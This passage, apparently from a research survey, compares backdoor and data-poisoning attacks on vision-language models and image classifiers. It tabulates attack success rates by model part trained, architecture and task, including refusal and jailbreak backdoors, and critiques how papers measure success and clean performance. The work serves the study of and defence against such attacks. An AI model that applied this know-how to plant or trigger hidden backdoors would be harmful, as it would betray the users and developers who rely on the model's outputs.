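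Some attacks with a tick for VLMs may therefore work mainly through the language model, and might do much the same to a model that can't process images. They also wouldn't work on a driver-assistance system that always sends its VLM the same question about the road, but an attacker could still put an image trigger on a roadside sign. A comparison should state whether the trigger is in the image, the text or both and, if both, how well each part works alone.

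### Which part of the model changes

These models use different connectors. LLaVA has a small network that converts each image feature separately. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a larger component, the Q-Former, which condenses the image into fewer features. Flamingo, an earlier model, feeds image features into extra layers inside the language model.

Attacks also differ in which parts of the model they train. The next table combines the classification in *BackdoorVLM* with the descriptions in two later papers. BadVision makes the vision encoder process any triggered image as if it were another image the attacker chose.

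| Part that training changes | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Connector | VL-Trojan, MABA, TrojVLM, VLOOD, FreqDoor |
| Connector and language model | Shadowcast |
| Language model | The attack of Lin and colleagues |
| Vision encoder | BadVision |
| All three parts | BadToken |

In *FreqDoor*, the attacker chooses to train only the connector, which takes less compute because it has far fewer weights than the other parts. When the attacker supplies only data, the victim decides which parts to train, so the entry describes the experimental setup rather than the attack.

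*BackdoorVLM* tested how much this choice matters, using a patch trigger on LLaVA-1.5 at a 5% poisoning rate. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs).

| Part trained | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
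| All three parts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Which part of the model the victim trains hardly matters when the attack aims to cause refusals or jailbreaks, but it matters more for the other goals. Training the vision encoder works better for making the model respond as if it had been given a different picture, while training the language model works better for swapping one word for another. This makes sense because the encoder determines what the language model receives, and the language model produces the words.

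The victim's choice of training method could also make the backdoor much stronger or weaker, even when the same parts of the model are trained. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added ones. When the researchers used it on the language model and connector, the ASR for perceptual hijack was 93.6%, compared with 59.5% for ordinary training of the same parts.

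### Image classifiers differ too

Image classifiers also differ in architecture. Tajalli and colleagues repeated most of their attacks on three classifiers for CIFAR-10. ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT-Small is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and learns how they relate.

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
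| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |

WaNet and BppAttack almost always succeed on ResNet18 and mostly fail on the transformer, ViT-Small. Grond and Adap-Blend do better on ViT-Small than on either convolutional network. BppAttack would therefore rank well ahead of Adap-Blend on ResNet18 but behind it on ViT-Small.

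The transformer was also a weaker classifier. When trained without poison, it classified 80.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18. Some of the drop for WaNet and BppAttack could therefore come from how well the transformer learned the task rather than from its design. This can't explain everything, because Grond and Adap-Blend had higher ASRs on the same model.

Stealth results don't carry over reliably between architectures either. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by the traces they leave in a model's features. The ranking for ResNet18 was similar to the one for VGG16 (a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings) but much less similar to the one for ViT-Small (0.35). Their parameter measures don't apply to the transformer, because they are computed on channels that it lacks. This is a problem for research on VLMs, whose vision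 encoders are usually transformers.

### Recent attacks by model, task and goal

Papers from 2026 show how much a single tick would have to cover.

| Attack | Models tested | Task | What the trigger causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | CLIP, ALBEF, FLAVA, UniCL | Classification, image–text search | The image matches a chosen concept |
| Text-guided backdoor | CLIP, BLIP-2 | Image search, question answering | A chosen image or a fixed answer |
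| FreqDoor | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA | Captioning, question answering | Fixed text in an otherwise normal answer |
| Phantasia | BLIP, BLIP-2, LLaVA | Captioning, question answering | An answer to the attacker's question |
| Programmable backdoor | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL, MiniGPT-v2 | Captioning | A caption that the attacker chooses after training |

An attack's success can depend as much on the task as on the model. Liang and colleagues tested CLIP in two ways: by having it compare images with short texts, and by keeping its image features and training a new final layer on labelled photographs. The BadNets patch had an ASR of 97.0% in the first test and 0.2% in the second, although both used the same backdoored encoder. The ASR of BadCLIP++ fell less, from 99.99% to 87.4%.

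Liang and colleagues also reused poisoned samples made with one version of CLIP to attack other models. In tests with a new final layer, the ASR was 98.7% on another version of CLIP, 86.1% on FLAVA, 78.9% on ALBEF and 76.9% on UniCL. The attack also works on other matching models, then, but these results don't show whether it works on models that write text.

The text-guided backdoor is harder to classify because it was tested on both image search and question answering. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, use an ordinary word as the trigger. In one test, a user searches for a picture by supplying a similar one and describing what should be different. If the description contains the word "flower", the search returns the attacker's chosen picture first in 98.6% of cases. The user activates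 the backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker needs no access to the model at that point. In another test, a system for medical questions gives a fixed answer whenever a question contains the word "gray". Both tests use CLIP as the main model, so knowing which model was attacked isn't enough to tell whether an attack targets search or question answering.

The attacks on text-generating models differ mainly in their goals. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) train a model to answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. A user who asks what a person is holding might be told which colours are most prominent in the picture. The answer is true of the image, so it looks less suspicious than a fixed phrase, but it is also harder to score. In one test on BLIP, every triggered caption did what the attacker wanted, but the ASR was only 20.4% because Tran and Nguyen calculated it from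 the output's similarity to a reference answer. That figure can't be compared with the share of captions that mention a dog.

Lin and colleagues' attack lets the attacker choose the target caption after the victim has trained the model. They compared it with a version of TrojVLM that they had extended to several target captions. TrojVLM succeeded 97.6% of the time for targets in its training data and never for a new target. Their faint trigger succeeded 86.0% of the time for new targets. Both attacks target models that write captions, and a table with a tick for each attack would not show this difference.

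*FreqDoor* has one goal and targets one kind of model, but its results still vary by model and dataset. On the simpler of its two captioning datasets, the ASR is above 98% for all three models. On COCO, a larger and more varied set of photographs, it is 89.3% for BLIP-2, 83.6% for InstructBLIP and 54.5% for LLaVA. Results from the simpler dataset alone would not show that the attack fails nearly half the time against LLaVA on COCO.

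### Which model families researchers have tested

Most of the evidence on text-generating models comes from open models, especially LLaVA and the BLIP family. Qwen3-VL is the newest family tested in more than one of these papers. Lin and colleagues report that their faint trigger had an ASR of 77.7% on it, compared with 86.0% on LLaVA-1.6 and 82.3% on MiniGPT-v2. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), which proposes a defence, tested three older image triggers on Qwen3-VL at four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without the defence, each trigger had an ASR of 100% at every size, so larger models were no harder to attack.

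One of those triggers was BadNets. In *BackdoorVLM*, a BadNets patch made Qwen2.5-VL refuse to answer in only 5.2% of cases. The two papers also used different tasks and training data, so the gap between 5.2% and 100% doesn't show that Qwen became more vulnerable between versions. An entry that said only "Qwen" would hide the differences in both version and experiment.

None of these papers puts a backdoor into a model from the GPT or Gemini families. *BackdoorVLM* names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of advanced systems, but its experiments use two much smaller open models. The results for open models make it reasonable to worry about proprietary ones, which also learn from large amounts of outside data. But an ASR measured on open models can't be assumed to hold for proprietary models, because their developers may filter the data or train the models differently. The right entry for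 these families is therefore "not tested" rather than a cross.

### What to record instead of a tick

A useful entry names the kind of model the attack was designed for and the exact models tested, with their versions and sizes. It gives the task, the attack's goal and the part of the model that training changed. It also gives a separate ASR for each model, including the failures, and records whether the attacked model still worked on ordinary inputs. The following entries use results from this section.

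| Attack | Designed for | Task and goal | ASR on each model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Image classifiers | Classification, chosen class | ResNet18 98.5%, VGG16 99.4%, ViT-Small 22.1% |
| Blended | Image classifiers | Answering instructions, refusal | LLaVA-1.5 97.3%, Qwen2.5-VL 64.3% |
| BadCLIP++ | Matching models | Classification, "banana" | CLIP 99.99% |
| FreqDoor | Text-generating models | Captioning COCO, inserted text | BLIP-2 89.3%, InstructBLIP 83.6%, LLaVA 54.5% |

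If a table has room for only one column of ticks, "Designed for text-generating VLMs" is the safest heading because readers can check it against each attack's own paper. Every tick and cross in the last column of *CBV* would stay the same under this heading, but the crosses would no longer suggest that the older attacks can't work on VLMs. That is a separate claim, which depends on Guo and colleagues' experiments.

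## Measuring attack success and clean performance together

The success rates in the last table don't show how often the models give the attacker's output without a trigger, or how much worse they have become at their ordinary tasks. An attack can reach an ASR of 100% by breaking the model, and an attack that has no effect leaves ordinary performance unchanged. Lyu therefore describes a good attack as one with both a high ASR and high accuracy on clean data. Both numbers need a control, because a model without a backdoor can also produce the attacker's output, and training can change a model's scores for reasons unrelated to the attack.

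### The formulas

Let f be the attacked model, g a matched clean baseline, T(x) the input x with the trigger added, t the attacker's target and y the correct answer. Then

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

False activation rate = Pr[ f(x) = t | y ≠ t ]

Change in clean performance = S(f) − S(g),

where S is the score on ordinary test inputs and the vertical bar means "among inputs for which". In practice, each probability is a count of test inputs divided by their total. Papers give the change in clean performance either in points or as a percentage, and the two are easy to confuse: a fall from 80% to 76% is a loss of 4 points, or 5%.

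The condition y ≠ t removes inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", a correct classifier calls a triggered picture of a bird a bird, with or without a backdoor. Suppose that a share q of the test inputs belongs to the target class and the model classifies all of these correctly. Leaving them in gives a measured rate of

(1 − q) × ASR + q.

Counting inputs that already belong to the target class inflates ASR. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10%, and an attack with a true ASR of 50% would score 55%. With two equally common classes, the classifier with no backdoor would score 50%. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues doesn't exclude these inputs, so anyone who copies it would need to exclude them.

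Some attacks need a narrower test set. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) edit a classifier's weights so that it labels triggered pictures of one chosen class as another, such as deer as horse. They measure the ASR only on triggered pictures of deer. This suits their attack, but an ASR of 90% on deer is a smaller achievement than 90% on pictures from every other class.

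Captions have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Guo and colleagues want the model to write "dog" for any human, but some photographs of people also contain a dog. A clean model would mention the dog, and its caption would count as a success. *CBV* doesn't mention removing such photographs, but another of its experiments suggests that they don't inflate the result much. The researchers tried six other substitutions on LLaVA, including jellyfish for car and cactus for piano. A clean model would hardly ever mention a jellyfish in a street scene, yet the captioning ASRs for the six pairs were between 84.3% and 87.9%, about the same as the 85.8% for dogs.

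### Scoring free text

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier outputs the target class. For free text, researchers need a rule to decide which answers count as the attacker's output, and every rule will misclassify some answers.

The strictest rule requires an exact string, as in the refusal test in *BackdoorVLM*, where the model has to reproduce one fixed sentence. A refusal in other words would count as a failed attack, although the user would still get no answer. Accidental successes are very unlikely, and the original LLaVA and Qwen models both scored 0.0%. In the benchmark's jailbreak test, responses are scored only by how they begin, with "Sure, here is" counted as compliance and "I'm sorry, but" as refusal. This may misclassify a response that opens with "Sure" but contains nothing harmful, or one that gives harmful instructions without that opening.

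A keyword rule, like the one in *CBV*, counts any output that contains the target word as a success. If the attack is supposed to replace a man with a dog, the rule misses "puppy" but accepts "there is no dog in the picture" and "a man and a dog", even though the second still mentions the man. *BackdoorVLM* uses a stricter rule for its own substitution and counts an answer only if "banana" appears in place of "car".

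Some attacks aim to remove a word from the model's output. One of the two attacks in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) is tested on images for which a clean model's caption includes "cat", and it succeeds if the backdoored model's caption omits that word. A model that produced only gibberish would score 100% by this rule. Even a second clean model would score above zero, because two good models don't always mention the same things. Running a second clean model on the same images would show how much of the attack success rate comes from such disagreement.

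When the target is a whole caption, researchers can't measure success by checking for a single word. Lin and colleagues convert the output and the target caption into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and count a success if the cosine similarity is at least 0.6. They chose this threshold to maximise Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored outputs that pass minus the share of clean outputs that pass. If 90% of the backdoored outputs and 5% of the clean ones pass, J is 0.85. The threshold is reasonable, but researchers should choose it on different outputs from those they report, or the reported ASR will be slightly too high.

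Lin and colleagues also checked how often the rule recognises a correct caption. They showed each model only the small picture used as the trigger and compared its description with the target caption. The descriptions passed 90.0% of the time for LLaVA-1.6 and 85.7% for Qwen3-VL. These rates are rough ceilings on the ASR, and they account for part of the difference between the two models. With the faint trigger, the ASR was 86.0% on LLaVA and 77.7% on Qwen, a gap of 8.3 points. As shares of the ceilings, the results are 95.6% and 90.7%, a gap of about 5 points.

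A judging model can decide whether the output serves the attacker's goal. It handles synonyms and paraphrases, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a word search. *ReShift* (2026), an attack on VLMs that reason step by step before answering, calculates its success rate with a simple rule that compares the final answer with the target. It uses a judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, only to rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for consistency with the answer. This division is sensible, but Qwen3-32B can't process images, so it could give top scores to fluent reasoning that misdescribes the picture.

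Researchers can correct for a rule's mistakes if they measure them. Suppose that the rule accepts a share s of the true successes and a share e of the failures. If the true ASR is p, the measured rate is sp + e(1 − p), so

p = (measured rate − e) / (s − e).

If a scoring rule accepts 95% of successful attacks (s) and 5% of failed ones (e), a measured rate of 77% corresponds to a true ASR of 80%. Estimating s and e requires someone to label a random sample of outputs by hand. The sample should include failed attacks, because e can't be estimated from successes alone.

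### What the rate would be without a backdoor

An ASR is one of four rates that researchers can measure with the same test inputs:

| | Input without the trigger | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Base rate | Effect of the trigger alone |
| Backdoored model | False activation rate | ASR |

The jailbreak test in *BackdoorVLM* shows why the other three matter. The wave pattern below is a trigger from Barni and colleagues that adds faint, regular light and dark bands across the whole image.

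| Model and trigger | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, patch | 35.6% | 26.1% | 32.3% |
| LLaVA, wave pattern | 35.6% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA, Blended | 35.6% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen, patch | 7.5% | 15.4% | 37.2% |

The backdoored LLaVA complies with 32.3% of harmful instructions when the patch is present and 26.1% when it is absent, so the patch adds only 6.2 points. The original LLaVA complies more often than the backdoored model does with the patch. On Qwen, the attack success rate (ASR) is similar, at 37.2%, but the patch adds almost 22 points, so ASR alone doesn't show how much effect the patch has.

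The pattern probably arises because the training data pairs harmful instructions with compliance when the trigger is present and with refusals when it is absent. A model that recognises the trigger can learn both responses, as LLaVA did with Blended. If it can't tell inputs with the trigger from those without it, it learns to comply with some harmful instructions and refuse others, whether or not the patch is there.

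The same happened when the attack's target was to replace "car" with "banana". The original LLaVA never made this substitution. After training with the patch, it did so for 11.2% of inputs without the patch and 17.1% of inputs with it. Most of the substitutions on inputs with the patch were therefore caused by the poisoned data regardless of the trigger.

*ReShift* reports the false activation rate beside every ASR, which exposes a similar failure. In its tests of BadVision on Qwen2.5-VL, the ASRs were 27% and 18% on two sets of questions unlike the training data. The false activation rate was 24% on both sets, so the trigger made the attacker's answer 3 points more likely on the first set and 6 points less likely on the second.

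Eggen and colleagues optimise their trigger to push an image towards the target class, and such a trigger can also fool a model that has no backdoor. They therefore tested the same triggered images on the clean model. The results below are averages of ten runs, for ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT).

| Classifier and substitution | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, one type of blood cell for another (basophil to eosinophil) | 0% | 89% |
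| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet18, deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| ViT, car to truck | 91% | 95% |

All four backdoored models have an ASR of about 90%. The backdoor accounts for all of that success in the first model, but in the last, the trigger would have worked nearly as well without the backdoor.

*CBV* needs this control because its trigger is also an optimised pattern. Guo and colleagues designed it to reduce the similarity that CLIP finds between an image and its caption. That objective doesn't favour dogs, so a clean model would probably mention them no more often than usual. But the paper reports neither an ASR for the unattacked model nor a false activation rate.

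Once both rates are available, there are two ways to combine them. One is to subtract the control rate b from the ASR. The other is to calculate (ASR − b)/(1 − b), the attack's success among inputs that wouldn't have produced the target anyway. This second formula assumes that the backdoor never prevents a success that would have happened without it. For the attack by Lin and colleagues on LLaVA-1.6, the two methods give different impressions:

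| Trigger | ASR | Clean model | Difference | Success among remaining inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted in the corner | 92.0% | 43.3% | 48.7 points | 85.9% |
| Faint noise | 86.0% | 1.7% | 84.3 points | 85.8% |
| Patch with no recognisable content | 87.7% | 2.0% | 85.7 points | 87.4% |

The pasted picture has the highest ASR, but a clean model often describes it too, because the picture is visible. This trigger is by far the worst of the three by subtraction, but as good as the noise by the other formula. Subtraction puts it at a disadvantage because a trigger with a control rate of 43.3% can gain at most 56.7 points. Papers should report both raw rates so that readers can do either calculation.

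### How precise an ASR is

A test uses a sample of inputs, and another sample would give a slightly different ASR. For a measured rate p on n independent inputs, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n ).

An ASR of 85% measured on 1,000 inputs has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. The margin is 7 points with 100 inputs, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 4,900 inputs. The decimals in a table can therefore suggest far more precision than the test had. *CBV* reports its ASRs to a hundredth of a point but doesn't give the number of test images.

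The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate. The captioning ASRs of TrojVLM and CBV on LLaVA (94.6% and 85.8%) differ by 8.8 points. With 1,000 test images each, the margin of error on that difference would be 2.6 points. With 100 each, it would be 8.2 points, only just smaller than the difference. The jailbreak test would need about 410 instructions in each condition for the 6.2 points added by the patch to exceed the margin of error. Testing both conditions on the same inputs usually reduces the uncertainty, because a paired analysis can ignore inputs that gave the same result in both.

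Attacks in the same table can also have test sets of very different sizes. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* includes an attack triggered by a concept in the image, so only images containing that concept can be used to test it. In the paper's worked example, 970 of the 1,000 test images measure clean performance and the other 30 measure attack success, while the older attacks are each tested on 1,000 triggered images. At an ASR of 90%, the margin of error for 30 images is 11 points.

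The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where its margin shrinks towards zero. If none of n inputs activates the backdoor, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *ReShift* reports a false activation rate of 0.00 on one test set of 500 questions. Even if the count was exactly zero, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

These margins account only for the choice of test inputs. Retraining the same attack can change the ASR much more, as happened with the five WaNet models trained with different seeds. Eggen and colleagues therefore calculate their intervals from ten runs. For one pair of tissue types, the average ASR was 85% with a margin of 10 points. With ten runs, that margin implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 15 points, so one run would have given an unreliable estimate.

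### Clean performance needs a matched baseline

In *BackdoorVLM*, the backdoored Qwen models have a CIDEr score of about 138 for their captions, compared with 37.6 for the original model. The increase comes from the fine-tuning, not the poisoning. Captions get a higher CIDEr score when they share phrases with human-written captions of the same image, especially phrases that are rare in the dataset. The original Qwen can describe a photograph well and still score badly because its answers have a different style and format. Fine-tuning on captions from the same dataset taught it the expected style.

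The baseline in this benchmark is the model before any fine-tuning, so the difference from the backdoored model has two parts:

backdoored − original = (matched clean − original) + (backdoored − matched clean).

A change in a model's clean score can come from ordinary fine-tuning as well as from the attack. The effect of fine-tuning can hide a loss caused by the attack, as it might for the captions, or be mistaken for one. In question answering, LLaVA's score fell from 76.7 to about 75.2 and Qwen's from 83.1 to about 81.7. The researchers describe this as minor degradation, but the backdoors may not have caused it at all. LLaVA scored 75.3 after the patch attack, which never made it refuse, and 75.1 after Blended, which made it refuse 97.3% of the time. Since the score fell almost as much without a working backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the loss.

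A fine-tuned baseline may still have had less training than the backdoored model. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM BLIP-2 on clean captions, then trained it further to add TrojVLM's backdoor. On clean Flickr8k images, its CIDEr score was 113.5 before the second stage and between 114.7 and 116.9 after it. The poisoned captions are unlikely to have improved the model, but the extra training may have. A matched baseline would have had the same amount of extra training on clean data.

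To build a matched baseline, researchers start from the same weights as the backdoored model and replace each poisoned sample with its clean original, since deleting the poisoned samples would leave the baseline with less data. They also train both models several times, because a single pair could differ by chance. For an attack that edits a finished model, like the one by Eggen and colleagues, the unedited model already serves as the matched baseline.

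Comparison with a matched baseline measures the attack's effect on the model but doesn't always show whether a victim would notice it. Someone who downloads a finished model has no clean version to compare it with and can only check whether it meets a published score or their own minimum, as the user in *BadNets* does. That user could miss a 3-point loss even if it was clearly an effect of the attack.

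### What *CBV* found

The next table gives CBV's attack success rate (ASR) on each of the four VLMs, along with each model's score before and after the attack. The accuracy figures are for question answering.

| Model | ASR, captions | CIDEr | Change | ASR, questions | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 85.77% | 131.20 to 121.08 | −7.7% | 84.89% | 78.21% to 74.86% | −3.35 points |
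| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.83% | 119.61 to 112.16 | −6.2% | 85.87% | 77.11% to 75.04% | −2.07 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.12% | 140.33 to 136.67 | −2.6% | 83.58% | 80.31% to 79.36% | −0.95 points |
| InstructBLIP | 87.71% | 132.43 to 131.31 | −0.8% | 85.55% | 79.82% to 76.85% | −2.97 points |

Guo and colleagues describe this as "nearly no degradation". That is fair for InstructBLIP's captions, but LLaVA's fall of 7.7% is hard to describe that way. The size of the drop also depends on the score used, as LLaVA's captions lost only 2.6% on BLEU.

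The paper calls the baseline "None" and doesn't say how it was trained. The baseline was probably fine-tuned on captions too, because its Qwen version has a CIDEr of 140, close to the fine-tuned Qwen models in *BackdoorVLM* and far above the original Qwen model's 37.6. A request for short captions could also have raised the score.

The ASRs are stable across models and tasks and when the researchers change parts of the method, but the clean scores vary much more. When the researchers used other image classifiers to choose the region to repaint, or other diffusion models to repaint it, the ASR for question answering on LLaVA stayed between 83.4% and 85.3%, while the accuracy ranged from 70.23% to 78.18%. Accuracy varied almost as much among these versions of one attack as among the eleven attacks in the main comparison, where it ranged from 70.01% to 78.23%.

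The attacks therefore can't be ranked by the accuracy column. In its standard form, CBV comes fifth of the eleven on LLaVA. It would come ninth with the classifier that gave 70.23%, and second with the diffusion model that gave 78.18%. The attacks can't be ranked by CIDEr either. CBV's standard form has the lowest CIDEr score of the eleven on LLaVA, but changing the classifier raises it from 121.08 to 126.28, which would put it third.

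The failed attacks also suggest that the backdoor is not what lowers accuracy. Narcissus and Invisible Poison had ASRs of 5.4% and 10.2% for question answering on LLaVA, yet the model's accuracy fell by about 8 points with each. HTBA had an ASR of 6.1% and did not lower accuracy. If the backdoor caused the losses, attacks that barely implant one shouldn't differ this much. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause, but *CBV* reports no repeated runs that would confirm it.

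Some of the figures may also be copying errors. For MiniGPT-v2, the accuracies with three of the classifiers are 77.83%, 73.93% and 74.32%, which are exactly the accuracies of Narcissus, HTBA and Sleeper Agent, in the same order, in the main comparison. A table on question answering also pairs its accuracies with 85.77% and 83.83%, which are the standard attack's ASRs for captions. An ASR and an accuracy are informative as a pair only if both come from the same model and task.

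Differences can be much smaller when every attack is trained the same way. *BackdoorVLM* did this with LLaVA at a poisoning rate of about 1%, and all the question-answering scores were between 75.1 and 75.3. At about 5%, the scores for three image triggers differed by up to 2 points. But one of these triggers, the patch, scored about 75.2 in one experiment at that rate and 74.2 in another, so even a 2-point gap between attacks may be partly due to the setup.

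### Reading the pair

The simplest way to compare attacks on both measures is to plot them, with the loss in clean performance on one axis and the ASR on the other. An attack is beaten if another has at least as high an ASR and at most as large a loss, and does better on one of the two. The results for question answering on LLaVA in *CBV* give these points:

| Attack | ASR | Loss in accuracy (points) |
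|---|---|---|
| MABA | 93.95% | 1.02 |
| VL-Trojan | 91.12% | 6.66 |
| BadToken | 89.44% | 2.80 |
| TrojVLM | 89.13% | 7.87 |
| CBV | 84.89% | 3.35 |
| Shadowcast | 63.81% | 7.85 |
| Invisible Poison | 10.15% | 8.20 |
| Sleeper Agent | 7.83% | 2.98 |
| CBAVR | 7.38% | 3.66 |
| HTBA | 6.07% | −0.02 |
| Narcissus | 5.40% | 8.03 |

MABA beats every attack except HTBA on both attack success and clean performance. HTBA is an exception only because it did not reduce the model's clean performance, and it barely implanted a backdoor. Requiring a minimum ASR excludes such cases. MABA and BadToken both beat CBV, but BadToken's accuracy is only about half a point higher, a difference far smaller than the spread among CBV's own versions. An attack should count as beaten only if it trails by more than the variation between runs.

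Which attacks are on the plot also matters. MABA changes the text of its poisoned samples and CBV doesn't, so an attacker who can only alter images can't use MABA, however well it scores. Among the attacks that leave the text unchanged, only CBV has an ASR above 11%, so it compares well with them despite its loss in accuracy.

Each point also shows an attack at only one setting. *CBV* reports an ASR on LLaVA of about 60% at a poisoning rate of 2% and close to 80% at 4%, while clean performance falls as the rate rises. Guo and colleagues chose 5% as a compromise. Other researchers might accept a larger loss of clean performance for a higher ASR, which would make their attack look stronger even if it were no better. Plotting each attack at several poisoning rates gives a curve that lets readers compare ASRs at the same loss.

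If there is room for only one figure per attack, a comparison can still account for both measures by reporting the highest ASR each attack reaches without losing more than, say, 2 points of clean performance. Researchers have to fix this limit before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the outcome they want. CBV, for example, would fail on LLaVA with a limit of 2 points but pass with a limit of 4.

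A numerical limit on the loss of accuracy is clearer than a word such as "minimal". Eggen and colleagues call the loss minimal in all their experiments, but in one of them accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. With a limit of 2 percentage points, seven of their eight experiments on the vision transformer would pass, but only two of the eight on ResNet18. Average accuracy can also hide a larger loss in one class. With ten equally common classes, an overall fall of 5 points could come from a 50-point fall in one class and no change in the others.

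Combining ASR and accuracy into a single score hides differences between attacks. On LLaVA, the average of the two is 79.7 for TrojVLM and 79.9 for CBV, but TrojVLM's ASR is about 4 points higher and its loss in accuracy is more than twice as large. Averaging also gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy, and there is no reason why the two should count equally. This weighting would be even more arbitrary with CIDEr, which isn't a percentage and can exceed 100.

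Some attacks need a third measure, because the attacker wants the rest of a triggered answer to stay normal. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports the quality of triggered outputs separately and calls it "poisoned utility". In the Flickr8k tests by Lyu and colleagues, Blended had an ASR of 100% and TrojVLM 97.9%, but with the inserted text removed, Blended's captions had a CIDEr of only 4.5, against 114.3 for TrojVLM's. Blended is better by ASR alone, although its captions were useless. Caption quality wouldn't matter for an attack meant to make the model refuse, because the refusal replaces the whole answer.

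### Clean performance is only one kind of stealth

Abbasi and colleagues treat a smaller loss of clean accuracy as a sign of greater stealth. This is right for a user who tests the model on ordinary inputs and looks at the average score, but it doesn't show whether the attack is hidden from a person who reads the training data, a guard who sees the triggered input or an auditor who examines the weights. A failed attack can also have an excellent clean score and a small footprint.

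A user who sees only ordinary outputs may still notice a problem that barely affects the score. If a model added an advertisement to one caption in a hundred, its CIDEr score would fall very little, but anyone who read that caption would know something was wrong. Triggered inputs are also rare in most uses. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger and the false activation rate is 0.5%, the backdoor activates by mistake about 50 times for every time the attacker activates it.

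Lyu and colleagues report an extreme case in their results for an earlier attack, which they call Dynamic. In one question-answering test, its ASR was 97.4% and the backdoored model's clean score was 66.0, compared with 66.1 for the clean model. The attacker's text also appeared in 96.8% of answers to images without the trigger, which is the false activation rate. Such answers seem unlikely to score 66.0, because the researchers say they removed the inserted text only when scoring triggered images, so one of the figures may be wrong. If the 96.8% is right, the first few ordinary questions would have exposed the attack, even though its ASR and clean score look nearly perfect together.

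## Why one attack scores differently in different papers

Even a carefully measured ASR describes an attack in only one setup. Shadowcast, which makes a VLM mistake one thing for another, succeeded more than 95% of the time on one task in its own paper. Its ASR is 56% to 66% in *CBV* and 0.0% in *BackdoorVLM*. All three papers tested the same version of LLaVA, so the choice of model can't explain the differences.

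### Shadowcast in three papers

| | Xu and colleagues | *CBV* | *BackdoorVLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Trump to Biden, engine warning light to low-fuel light | Person to dog | Car to banana |
| Clean training data | 3,500 image descriptions | COCO captions or VQA v2 questions | 20,000 captions, questions and dialogues |
| Poisoned samples | 50 (1.4%) | 5%, number not given | 200 (about 1%) |
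| Training | LoRA, one pass through the data | Not stated | All weights of the language model and connector, two passes |
| Optimisation steps per image | 2,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Test images | Ordinary photographs | Triggered images | No trigger described |
| ASR on LLaVA | Over 95% and over 80% | 57.8% (captions), 63.8% (questions) | 0.0% |

Xu and colleagues chose pairs of similar concepts: two politicians and two dashboard lights. *BackdoorVLM* tried to turn cars into bananas, and explains the 0.0% by saying that Shadowcast was designed for similar concepts. This is plausible, because faint changes that make Biden resemble Trump to the model may not be enough to make a banana resemble a car. But *BackdoorVLM* didn't test a similar pair in its own setup, and other conditions also differed.

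For instance, the clean data probably contradicted the attack far more often in the benchmark. Shadowcast has no trigger, so every correctly described photograph of a car teaches the model the opposite of what the attacker wants. Cars are common in everyday photographs, but probably few of the 3,500 descriptions used by Xu and colleagues are of Trump or engine warning lights. If one in ten of the benchmark's 20,000 clean samples showed a car, the model would see ten correct examples for every poisoned one. The benchmark also added clean samples about cars for its car-to-banana test, to stop the model from making the substitution when there is no trigger. The benchmark paper doesn't say whether it did this for Shadowcast, where such samples would work against the attack.

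A shortage of poisoned samples is a less likely cause, because the benchmark's model was trained on 200 of them twice, for 400 exposures, while the original experiment's model was trained on 50 of them once.

In *CBV*, Guo and colleagues probably adapted Shadowcast to use a trigger. If so, their ASR of 56% to 66% describes a different attack from the original, which has no trigger. The paper measures ASR on triggered images but doesn't explain what that means for an attack without one. If Shadowcast had made LLaVA call people dogs in 58% of ordinary photographs, it would have ruined the model's captions, since many COCO photographs show people. But the model's CIDEr score on clean images was 121.8, about the same as for TrojVLM (121.3) and CBV (121.1), which both use a trigger.

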